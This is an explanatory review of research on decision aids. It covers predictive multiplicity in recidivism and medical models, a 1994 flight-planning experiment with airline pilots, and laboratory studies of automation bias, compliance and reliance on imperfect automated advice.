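- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developers replaced the best model with a single rival from the set.
- *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one rival in the set gives a different prediction from the best model.

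Ambiguity can be much larger than discrepancy, because different rival models can give conflicting predictions for different people. In one of the paper's examples, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and four models are each wrong about a different group. Every model is 75% accurate and any two give different predictions for 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. But the ambiguity is 100%, because nobody gets the same prediction from all four.

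They then measured both in real data on whether arrested people were arrested again. One dataset described 5,380 people by 18 features, such as age and number of prior offences. The best linear model was wrong about a third of the time. For each person, the researchers searched for the most accurate linear model that made the opposite prediction from the best model, and checked whether its error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. It was for 44% of people. The discrepancy was 17%, well below the formula's maximum of 66%.

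Across eight such datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In data on violent crime, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African Americans but 37.2% of white people. Marx and colleagues also compared the competing models for the 5,380-person dataset by how equal their accuracy was across ethnic groups. This did not settle which model to use, because 102 models were within 1% of the best on that criterion.

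### Models that differ only by chance

Developers rarely choose between such models deliberately. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it could return many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which model it returns may depend on the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting point.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this rate. Growth of about 10% a day fits both a β of 0.2 with a D of 10 days and a β of 0.6 with a D of 2 days. In the standard model, the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, if almost everyone is susceptible at the start. That is about 15% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second. A planning aid could recommend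 ten times as many hospital beds with the first pair as with the second, even though both fit the early data equally well.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar ambiguity in larger models. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and all were about 76% accurate on ordinary test images. On average, two of them disagreed on 16% of those images and on 51% of photographs of objects in less usual settings. Classifiers of a more accurate type disagreed less, on 6% and 25% respectively.

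The medical models had the same problem. Ten models for detecting eye disease in diabetic patients performed similarly on the standard test, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. In another test, the researchers ran models that predict kidney injury on hospital records they had altered by shifting the time of day and removing some laboratory tests. The changes reversed decisions by two models that differed only in their random seed, but mostly at different points in patients' records.

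Retraining can therefore help diagnose a flaw. D'Amour and colleagues would expect identically trained models to fail in the same way if the training data are misleading, as with the ink marks. If the models fail differently, the data did not determine the answer, and developers may be able to choose a better model without losing accuracy. In a preliminary test, a kidney model trained without the time of day was just as accurate on ordinary records.

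Published disagreement rates are probably too low, because changing only the seed explores a small part of the possible models. When Marx and colleagues used a simpler search of 1,100 models from a standard software package, they found an ambiguity of 10% instead of 44%. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that listing every model in the set is generally intractable, although feasible for some simple types such as small decision trees.

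*Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of deep vein thrombosis, found that models with similar overall performance gave individual patients very different predictions. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that predictions vary most near the boundary between the two answers, and that this disproportionately affects minority groups. One of the paper's own methods trades some accuracy for less disagreement between models.

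*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) suggests referring medical cases with unstable predictions to clinicians, and reports that this removes all measurable disagreement between models from the remaining cases. But models are less accurate on cases where they disagree, so clinicians would receive the harder ones. The study did not test how well clinicians would handle these cases.

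### Choosing the target and the costs

Developers have to choose what an aid should predict before they can measure its accuracy. They can't settle that choice by collecting more data, although more data could eventually show which of two epidemic models is right. Marx and colleagues' datasets include rearrest for any crime, rearrest for a violent crime and failure to appear in court. An aid built to predict one of these outcomes gives misplaced advice to a judge who is worried about another. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending, because many crimes never lead to an arrest.

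The relative harm of missed cases and false alarms also matters. If the aid estimates a patient's risk of sepsis as r, an alert is worthwhile when r times the harm of a missed case exceeds (1 − r) times the harm of a false alarm. If a missed case is four times as harmful, the aid should alert above a risk of 20%, and if it is nine times as harmful, above 10%. A patient with a 15% risk would therefore trigger an alert in a hospital that uses the second ratio but not in one that uses the first, even with the same model and records. Epic's argument for a higher threshold was partly about these harms.

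Developers can also account for the consequences of errors during training, through the *loss function*, which scores a model's errors as they tune it. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models* found that changing this function could leave overall performance similar while changing the classification of many patients.

Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes developing a decision aid as a series of "largely unspecified human decisions", including which data to use and how to prepare them. The effects of these decisions can be hard to predict. He cites research on college admissions in which including race as a predictor could make the process both fairer and more efficient, though leaving it out might seem fairer.

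### Limits of testing a model alone

These tests cannot show whether a user would notice or correct an error. A missed case of sepsis does little harm if the doctor recognises it anyway, but more if the lack of an alert reassures the doctor. When the second version of Epic's model caught sepsis, its first alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours (depending on the site) before any order suggesting that clinicians suspected it. This would have given doctors time to act, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

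Once an aid is in use, it is also hard to test the model separately from its users. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. If a false alarm prompted a doctor to place those orders for someone with organ failure from another cause, the study could have counted the alarm as correct. The researchers acknowledged that this might have inflated the model's measured accuracy, although sepsis rates had not changed noticeably since the new version was introduced.

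Some flaws are easier for users to notice than others. A doctor can see that a blood count is not back yet, but the screen may give no sign that the model is non-unique. Riley and colleagues observe in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that most clinical models give a single estimate of risk without its uncertainty. Unless the designers show several models' answers, a judge or doctor cannot know that an equally accurate model would have given different advice.

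## Experiments with professionals using a flawed aid

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what experts do with a flawed model's advice. Their experiment involved 30 airline pilots and a computerised route planner whose model was incomplete because it treated weather forecasts as certain. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In each of four cases, they had to decide how an aircraft in flight should respond to a storm ahead. The planner's advice was poor in one case and reasonable in the others, so the experiment could show both benefit and harm from the advice.

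### Three versions of the planner

The planner used two screens. One had a map of the United States with the aircraft, its possible routes, the current weather and a forecast for an hour later. The other gave the altitude, fuel and turbulence for each leg of a route, and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance. Every pilot had access to the same data, but each of three groups of ten used a different version:

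- The *sketching* group drew their own routes by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer worked out the altitudes, speeds, fuel and arrival times.
- The *on-request* group could also set limits on turbulence and rain, and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- The *automatic* group had both of these tools, but each case began with a suggested route already on the screen. The computer had searched for a route with no turbulence and no rain.

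The researchers told the pilots in the automatic group which limits the computer had used, and that they could accept its suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training, and the pilots thought aloud as they worked.

### Four storms

The table shows how many pilots in each group chose the route that the automatic version suggested. In Cases 2 and 4, the numbers also include pilots who chose a similar route on the same side of the storm.

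| Case | Suggested route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North of the storm, one of several reasonable routes | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | North of the storm, the most efficient direction | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | East, between two severe storms | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 4 | North of the storm, slightly quicker but with less margin | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

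In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago. The storms were too tall to fly over, so all 30 pilots went round the northern end. Nearly everyone who could get a route from the computer took it, whereas six of the ten sketchers stayed farther north, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p < .004). Layton and colleagues considered all of these northern routes reasonable, so the case shows that the aid influenced the pilots but not that it harmed them. The aid also saved some of them fuel, because two sketchers left the original route later than they should have.

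The planner's advice was clearly helpful in Case 2, a flight from Oakland to Joliet. The detours north and south of the storm were about equally long, but the northern one had tailwinds and the southern one had headwinds. Four sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Only one pilot in the on-request group and none in the automatic group went south.

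Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map, and Layton and colleagues gave this as part of the explanation. It can't be the whole explanation, because eight sketchers drew routes on both sides of the storm, so at least two of the four who went south must have had a northern route to compare with their southern one. In the on-request group, seven pilots never opened the wind map, and all but one of the group still went north. The planner's success was also partly luck, because it searched for the shortest route, which happened to have a tailwind.

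Case 3 exposed the flaw in the model. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and some were too tall to fly over. With its limits set to no turbulence and no rain, the planner recommended an eastern route through the gap between two large, severe storms. The gap was clear if the forecast was exactly right, but summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown and merged. The weather came from real records, and Layton and colleagues chose it because they knew the planner would give poor advice.

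A pilot who set the planner to accept light turbulence and light rain got a better route to the west. The strictest settings produced the more dangerous eastern route because the planner applied them to the forecast without allowing for error. Four pilots in the automatic group took the eastern route, compared with three in the on-request group and one in the sketching group.

The difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten is not statistically significant. If the version of the planner had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about 30% of the time. Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in their NASA report on the same experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The ratio is correct, but it depends on a difference of three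 pilots. Layton and colleagues also wrote that a design could induce 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan. Since one sketcher in ten chose the same route without any suggestion, the design's own contribution was probably smaller than 40%.

Case 3 was still difficult for participants who sketched their routes. Two of them made six attempts each before settling on a route. Another went east around the entire storm system, using 24% more fuel than the western route.

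Case 4 had no single right answer. A lone thunderstorm near Dallas, drifting slowly north-east, was in the path of a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The planner suggested passing to the north, although pilots normally try to pass upwind of a thunderstorm. Going south used 368 pounds more fuel, or about 2%, and took three minutes longer, but it left more room if the storm grew or moved. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three kept to the original route at a higher altitude. The automatic group went north slightly more often, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

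Layton and colleagues could not tell whether the ten who went south gave safety more weight than the planner's search did or had different beliefs about how the storm would behave. In the first case, the planner's suggestion did not suit their priorities.

### How full automation would have compared

Layton and colleagues did not test full automation, but a system that flew the automatic version's suggestion without leaving the decision to a pilot would always have taken the efficient route in Case 2 and the poor route in Case 3.

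| Less desirable choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic suggestion | Full automation (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 2: less efficient southern route | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Case 3: poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

On these two cases, pilots with automatic suggestions did better than full automation would have. All ten took the efficient route when the advice was good, and six rejected the advice when it was poor. In the accept-or-reject formula, a₁ was 100% and a₀ was 40%, so the pilots corrected some of the planner's mistakes without introducing any of their own, though this took up their time. A different default could also have helped, since an automated system that tolerated light turbulence and rain would have flown west in Case 3.

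The comparison between sketching and automatic suggestions is closer, and it depends on how common storms like those in Case 3 are. If one flight in 100 met weather like Case 3 and the rest met weather like Case 2, the rates in the table imply that sketching would put 3,960 of 10,000 flights on the less efficient route and 10 on the poor one. Automatic suggestions would put none on the less efficient route and 40 on the poor one. They would do less harm unless the poor route was more than 132 times as bad as wasting 3% of the fuel and eight minutes. An airline might well think that flying between two severe storms is worse than that. Rates from groups of ten are also too uncertain to show which method does less harm.

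In 1994, Layton and colleagues thought full automation of flight planning would remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. They knew of no adequate way for a computer to reason about uncertain events, which was the planner's problem in Case 3, or to trade safety against cost and comfort, as the pilots had to do in Case 4. The pilots liked the planner, though, and all the routes they chose in Cases 1, 2 and 4 were acceptable, whichever version they used. One pilot wanted it for airline operations and predicted, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it."

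### Why drawing a route changed the choice

The clearest evidence about the pilots' reasoning comes from what they said aloud during Case 1. The sketchers had to build their routes one leg at a time, so once past the northern edge of the storm, they had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing east for another leg. They zoomed in on the map and saw that the direct leg passed close to the storm's forecast position. This led them to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go," one of them said.

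Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 viewed it on the national map and decided it looked fine. One asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, checked the arrival time and remaining fuel, and accepted it. Nothing he said suggested he had thought about errors in the forecast.

Having the details on the screen was evidently not enough to keep pilots from accepting the computer's suggestion. In Case 1, nine of the ten on-request pilots displayed the network of air routes, almost as many as the sketchers, yet nine of the ten took the suggestion. The sketchers had to choose a leg beside the storm to finish their route, which gave them a reason to study that area.

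Layton and colleagues had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty in general, but they had not foreseen this result. When they designed Case 1, they had overlooked how the uncertain forecast might affect the sketchers' choice. They compared this oversight to that of the pilots in the automatic group, and concluded that designers need to work through specific scenarios in detail and then test their predictions on users.

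Case 3 needs a different explanation, because the automatic group did consider alternatives. Nine of its ten pilots worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the on-request group, a statistically significant difference. The automatic group also consulted almost as much information as the sketchers. In both groups, all ten pilots looked at the radar and five looked at the winds. Eight pilots in the automatic group looked at the weather fronts, compared with all ten sketchers.

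Several pilots in the automatic group still chose the eastern route. After seeing the suggestion, they worked out a western alternative but rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. Seeing no other plausible option, they went back to the suggestion. They had ruled out the alternative on turbulence alone, and they gave no sign of considering how the eastern route would fare if the storms moved.

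One pilot began by comparing the suggested route with the original one before he had looked at the weather. He then drew a western route, rejected it because of the turbulence and accepted the suggestion. In the debriefing, he said that he would prefer the western route.

A pilot in the on-request group started from much the same point but reached a different decision. He asked for a route with no turbulence or rain, and the planner gave him the eastern one. He drew a western route and found the turbulence that had ruled out that route for his colleague, but he avoided it by changing the altitude of the affected leg. After a long look at how the weather was developing, he chose the western route and noted that he might have to modify it later.

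The sketcher who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. He planned the first part of the flight while looking at the forecast map, which showed storms just south of Pueblo, Colorado. The current map, which was the relevant one so early in the flight, showed none there. He turned east to avoid the storms, then chose each later leg separately and never compared the whole route with a western one. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Planning leg by leg had made other pilots more careful in Case 1, but here it helped keep him from noticing the better route.

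Layton and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that designers can prevent poor decisions simply by making people do more of the work. Fewer sketchers chose the poor route, but the researchers argued that people make mistakes of their own, which designers have to weigh against the aid's.

This account of the pilots' reasoning is more convincing for Case 1 than for Case 3. In Case 1, the difference in choices was large, and the sketchers talked about the uncertain forecast while choosing. In Case 3, the difference was small, and part of the explanation relies on what pilots did not say. A pilot could have considered the uncertainty without mentioning it. The order of the four cases, which was the same for every pilot, may also have mattered, because the automatic group received two sound suggestions before the poor one. Some of them may have accepted the poor suggestion because they had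 come to trust the planner, whether or not the suggestion changed how they examined the weather.

Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between the pilots' performance and the amount or type of flying they had done, or their previous experience with computers. But with ten pilots in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest one.

### The case against "over-reliance" as an explanation

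Layton and colleagues thought that "over-reliance" on the planner, though a natural label for the automatic group's behavior, was too shallow to explain what happened. Nearly all the pilots in Case 3 developed and evaluated alternatives, so they did not accept the advice blindly. A designer also learns from the label only that something went wrong, whereas an explanation based on what pilots looked at, and why, suggests what to change.

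The planner could display the best route on each side of a storm, so that a pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn the pilot, or withhold a suggestion, when a route passes too close to a developing storm. Layton and colleagues did not test these ideas and warned that pilots might fixate on whatever routes the computer offered. Members of the same group later tested systems that critique a person's own solution.

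In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) took a similar position on mistakes in general, arguing that an investigation should start with an erroneous action rather than end with it. The resemblance may not be a coincidence, because Woods was on the committee for Layton's dissertation, which included the flight-planning experiment.

The objection is sound if "over-reliance" means blind acceptance. In the broader sense of depending on an aid when it is wrong, the four pilots in the automatic group who flew east did over-rely on it, and the think-aloud records help explain how. They also made commission errors, because they followed the recommendation even though the map showed severe storms on both sides of the route. Automation bias, in the sense of using advice as a substitute for checking, describes the group less well, because most of them sought other information.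 But several seem to have weighed that information only against the alternative, and then accepted the suggestion by default.

A warning to look at more information might have helped the pilots in Case 1 who approved a route from the national map, but it would probably have done little for those in Case 3, who had already looked at plenty. The pilots in Case 3 needed to examine the suggested route as critically as they had its rival.

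### Dispatchers and the effect of early suggestions

Airline dispatchers plan routes from the ground and help crews change them. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 dispatchers and kept everything else the same. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, reported on both the pilots and the dispatchers, 57 professionals in total.

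Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded that a computer's suggestion has a significant effect if it appears early, while a person is still evaluating the problem. It can influence how the person assesses the situation and evaluates the possible solutions. They found that poor advice can strongly influence people towards a poor decision.

The aid's effect on how people assess the situation is a problem for the usual assumption that users understand a problem before they receive advice and accept or reject it. A pilot who starts with a suggested route may check only whether it avoids the storm on the map, without asking where the storm might go, as a pilot with no suggestion would have to. If the suggestion shapes what users check, they can evaluate it conscientiously and still miss its flaws.

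One way to prevent this is to withhold the advice until the user has formed an opinion, but users may then reject correct advice more often, as the doctors perhaps did in the studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed. In Case 2, all the pilots who saw a good suggestion at the start chose correctly.

Including dispatchers makes it less likely that the results are peculiar to pilots. The dispatchers add less to the evidence about poor advice, because they worked on the same four cases. All 57 people faced only one weather pattern that the researchers had chosen to make the planner fail, and a different failure might have been easier or harder to notice.

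Smith, McCoy and Layton also described several causes of brittleness. Designers may fail to anticipate a situation, misjudge how their system will behave, or make mistakes when they build it. They may also deliberately use an oversimplified model because of cost, time or the limits of technology. An oversimplified model caused the flight planner's failure in Case 3, and its designers knew about the weakness before any pilot was tested on the case. The usual safeguard against these problems is to have a person make the final decision. In the experiment with pilots, that safeguard worked for six of the ten people who received the poor suggestion automatically.

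### Technicians directed by an expert system

The pilots could always ignore the planner's suggestions and draw their own routes. *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987) studied technicians who used a more controlling aid, an expert system that guided them through troubleshooting a malfunctioning device. In their review of earlier research, Smith and colleagues called this system "authoritarian by design". In practice, it depended on the technicians' cooperation but worked poorly with them.

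Smith and colleagues compared the technicians' difficulties with those of novices in Lucy Suchman's study, also from 1987, of a photocopier that gave expert guidance. Suchman traced the breakdowns in communication to four causes. Some instructions were ambiguous, and the procedures were too rigid to allow for unexpected events. The users had no direct access to the machine's reasoning, and the machine could not detect their misunderstandings. Someone who misread an instruction could therefore carry on with a procedure that no longer matched what the copier was doing, and the mismatch would go undetected.

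Roth and colleagues found similar problems among the technicians. Performance depended greatly on the technicians' expertise and how actively they took part in solving the problem. This would be expected if the system could not detect its own misinterpretations. Technicians who also work on the diagnosis may notice when a result makes no sense because they have their own idea of the fault, which those who only carry out instructions lack.

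The finding is weaker evidence about how to design an aid than the experiment with pilots is. Layton and colleagues assigned pilots to the three versions at random, so the version can explain the large differences in Case 1. Active technicians, by contrast, may have been more capable to begin with. If so, getting the others to be more active would not necessarily make them as successful. Active people can also go wrong, as did the sketcher who worked out his own way to the poor eastern route in Case 3.

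Letting an adviser take the lead is not always a mistake, either. Smith and colleagues cited research by Steven Shute and Philip Smith on specialists who helped people search for information. The specialists largely controlled the conversations and often chose the search commands with little or no explanation, yet their clients were quite satisfied. They also spent much of their time teaching clients about the subject, and the clients could say whether each suggested topic was relevant. The clients' satisfaction doesn't show that the results were correct, but the specialists could find out when they had misunderstood what a client wanted.

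An active user also benefits from knowing how the aid works. In another 1987 study that Smith and colleagues reviewed, Paul Lehner and Donald Zirk had people make simulated stock purchases with the help of an expert system. When users understood well how the system approached problems, the user and system together did better if they used different methods than if they used the same one. Different methods make shared errors less likely, and a user who understands the system is more likely to know which answer to trust.

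## Experiments on automation bias and compliance

The flight-planning experiment included only one case of clearly poor advice, and only ten pilots used each version of the planner. In the first experiment of Skitka's report to NASA, the aid failed twelve times in each student's session, so its results are better evidence of how often people go along with an aid's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 1999.

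### Gains and losses from an aid that is usually right

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. Their main task, which needed almost constant attention, was to follow a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press the correct button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did not respond. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a button, and the other half had only the map and gauges.

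On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, or about two-thirds. Nine of 39 students followed all six, and only one followed none. Error rates were somewhat lower but still high in a second study, which tested training and a second crew member as remedies. Its participants missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong directives.

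The aid was also useful when it was right, as the average numbers of correct responses show:

| Events | Students alone | Students with aid | Aid alone (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with right advice | 71.85 | 83.03 | 88 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 5.82 | 3.56 | 0 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 6.00 (by default) | 2.08 | 0 |
| All 100 | 83.68 | 88.67 | 88 |

Students with the aid got about 11 more of the 88 ordinary events right and about 6 fewer of the other 12, so they got about 5 more right overall.

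The scoring slightly understates the aid's benefit. Students without an aid couldn't follow a wrong directive, and the published totals add up only if Skitka counted all six wrong-directive events as correct for them. These students were right on only 82% of the 88 ordinary events. For both groups, Skitka also counted any button press as noticing an unannounced event, even if it was the wrong button.

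These results can be used to estimate how bad the aid would have to be before students did better without it. The aid added 11.18/88, or .127, correct responses for each event it handled properly, and cost 6.18/12, or .515, for each event it did not. If it failed on a share f of events and these rates stayed the same, the gain and loss would be equal when:

.127(1 − f) = .515f

The aid's benefit would vanish once about 20% of events had wrong or missing advice. That threshold would be about 23% if students without the aid had been right on 82% of the wrong-directive events, instead of being counted as right on all of them by default. The rates might change, because people may check an aid more often if it fails more often.

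Aiding had almost no advantage over full automation. The students corrected 5.64 of the aid's 12 failures but made mistakes on 4.97 of the events where it was right, so they beat the aid's inferred score by less than one event. The lenient scoring could account for a difference that small. Aided students were also no better than unaided students at following the target, and they found the session just as difficult. A system that pressed the buttons itself would have left them free to concentrate on the joystick. The comparison of scores treats all errors as equally harmful, though.

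### Why trust is not enough to explain the errors

On average, the aided students underestimated the aid's reliability. Skitka put it at 94%, both for announcing events and for giving correct directives, but the students' estimates averaged 81% and 82%. They also knew that the gauges were always right, so checking the relevant gauge would have settled any disagreement, regardless of how much they trusted the aid.

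Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and more commission errors (.66). The reported correlations between errors and students' estimates of how often the aid failed are negative, so students who thought it failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka, apparently by mistake, reported the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and found this hard to reconcile with the other results.

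This doesn't prove that suspicion protected the students, because Skitka asked for their estimates after the flights. Students who had caught more of the wrong directives would naturally have counted more of them.

### Failing to look, or discounting what one sees

Skitka ran three more studies to find out which of these leads people to follow wrong directives. In each, students read about a disagreement between a computer and a set of gauges. The researchers described the gauge readings and checked that the students had understood them, so nobody could overlook the gauges.

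In one study, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended turning that engine off, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose between the engines 18 times, with varying figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges and for the distance to the nearest airport. For example, the computer might be right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

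Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group favored neither. Most students followed the more reliable source, and they were about equally likely to follow either when the two were equally reliable. The averages were also close to zero in studies of 69 students who imagined a car with engine trouble (−0.01) and 61 students who imagined supervising a nuclear reactor (0.04).

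Skitka concluded that people make these errors mainly because they fail to check other information, not because they discount it. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from students who had no joystick to attend to and whose questionnaire stated both the contradiction and the reliability figures. People who choose sensibly in those conditions might still dismiss a gauge reading they glimpse during a flight.

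An average of zero can also hide individual preferences. In the engine study, the most common scores were around −.33 and +.33, so many students followed one source about two-thirds of the time. Skitka found no stable explanation for these differences. In each of the three studies, a different personality trait was associated with following the computer.

The car and reactor studies suggested another cause of commission errors, a preference for doing something over doing nothing. For half of the students in each study, the computer recommended stopping the car or shutting down the reactor while the gauges were normal. For the other half, the gauges indicated trouble and the computer did not. In the reactor study, the average scores imply that students chose to shut down the reactor about equally often in both cases, 68% of the time when the computer recommended it and 69% of the time when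 the gauges indicated trouble.

Students' preference for action depended on the risks. They were more inclined to stop the car in a safe neighbourhood, but showed no such preference in a dangerous one. They were also keener to shut down the reactor if overheating could release radioactivity.

A preference for action may have contributed to the commission errors in the flight experiment, where the wrong directives were to press a button when the gauges generally indicated no action or a different one. It can't explain the omission errors, in which students did nothing.

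### Pilots who remembered evidence that was not there

People may also believe that they have checked when they have not. In the 1998 study *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make omission and commission errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been present.

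These false memories make it hard to tell from interviews whether someone failed to look or discounted what they saw. A pilot who sincerely reports that the other instruments agreed with the aid may be describing what a real fault would have looked like. The think-aloud records from the flight-planning experiment are less prone to this problem because those pilots spoke while they worked.

The researchers also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This was an after-the-fact comparison, so perhaps careful pilots feel more accountable.

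### Three routes to a commission error

A more reliable method is to record what people look at. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated space-capsule life-support system that hid each reading until someone clicked on it. Engineering students had to diagnose faults, such as a leaking valve, and order the correct repair. An aid suggested a diagnosis, and the researchers warned the students to check it first. The researchers could tell from the clicks whether a student had opened every reading needed to confirm or reject the diagnosis.

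In their first experiment, 42 students used one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 followed the wrong diagnosis, while one of the 14 unaided students misdiagnosed the same fault. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The rate of these errors did not differ significantly between the three versions of the aid.

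As in Skitka's experiment, the aid did more good than harm on average. Aided students correctly identified almost all of the 18 faults that the aid got right, compared with 91% for the unaided group. The aid therefore added about 1.6 correct diagnoses per student on those faults and removed about 0.4 on the fault it got wrong.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, only seven had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Manzey and colleagues found that students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but those who missed it spent no longer than usual. If the students who missed it had noticed the contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway, they would probably have slowed down too.

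To investigate this further, Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had checked and what they had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, by three different routes:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower.
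- One reported the contradictory readings correctly but had followed the aid anyway, and could give no clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues called the second route "looking-but-not-seeing". It is hard to tell apart from discounting by questioning people afterwards. The three students who reported a normal nitrogen flow might have read it correctly, accepted the diagnosis and then misremembered the reading to fit the diagnosis, much like the pilots who remembered cues that were not there. However, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had trouble recalling what they had checked, and the timings in the first experiment also suggest inattention.

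Across the two experiments, 29 students made a commission error, and 16 of them had opened every necessary reading, so failing to look explains fewer than half of the errors. The results are more compatible with Skitka's broader idea that commission errors come mostly from a lack of attention, because people can look at a reading without paying much attention to it. But an instruction to open all the readings would not have helped those 16 students.

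In the second experiment, seeing the aid fail once also made students less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 2 accepted the later one, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail. In the groups that worked with the aid longest, students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and slowly recovered as the aid gave correct advice. They still checked more thoroughly, opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among those who had seen no early failure.

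A longer run of correct advice did not appear to make students more careless. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, 6 of 22 accepted a wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after 20. The groups were small, and results from a few hours in a laboratory may not hold after months of using a reliable aid.

The share of students who followed the first wrong diagnosis varied too much between experiments for any of these percentages to be treated as a general rate of over-reliance. It was 43% in one experiment and 20% in the other. Manzey and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments with the same kind of task, which had found rates from 21% to 75%.

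### Wrong advice compared with missing advice

An aid that gives wrong advice can steer its user away from the right answer, whereas one that gives no advice only leaves the user to solve the problem alone. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these two failures in another process-control simulation. After several trials with perfect advice, one group of participants unexpectedly received a wrong diagnosis and another received none. Earlier comparisons were harder to interpret because participants expected one kind of failure more than the other.

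When the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced the workload. Wrong advice lowered accuracy much more than missing advice did. Participants who lost the aid's advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate, which the researchers attributed to complacency. They recommended that an aid indicate when its advice is less certain, so that users know when to be careful.

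Skitka's students likewise followed 65% of wrong directives but missed only 41% of unannounced events. However, missing advice means different things in the two experiments. Someone diagnosing a known fault can presumably see that the aid has offered no diagnosis. A monitoring aid gives no alert when things are normal, so the user has no reason to look when it misses a real problem. Missing advice might therefore do more harm in a monitoring task than it did in this diagnosis task.

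### Measuring compliance and reliance separately

Research on alarms makes the same distinction between wrong signals and silence. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer reported that people did not make the best use of a warning system, and suggested that compliance and reliance might be separate dimensions of their trust in it. If the two are independent, false alarms should make people slower or less willing to respond to alerts, without affecting what they do when the aid is silent. Missed problems should make them watch the gauges during silence, without affecting how they respond to alerts.

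Researchers measure compliance by how often and how quickly people act on an alert. They can measure reliance by how often people accept the aid's silence, but many people who accept it will have checked the gauges first. A second task helps reveal this checking, because people who keep glancing at the gauges while the aid is silent will do worse at the second task. An eye tracker can record the glances directly.

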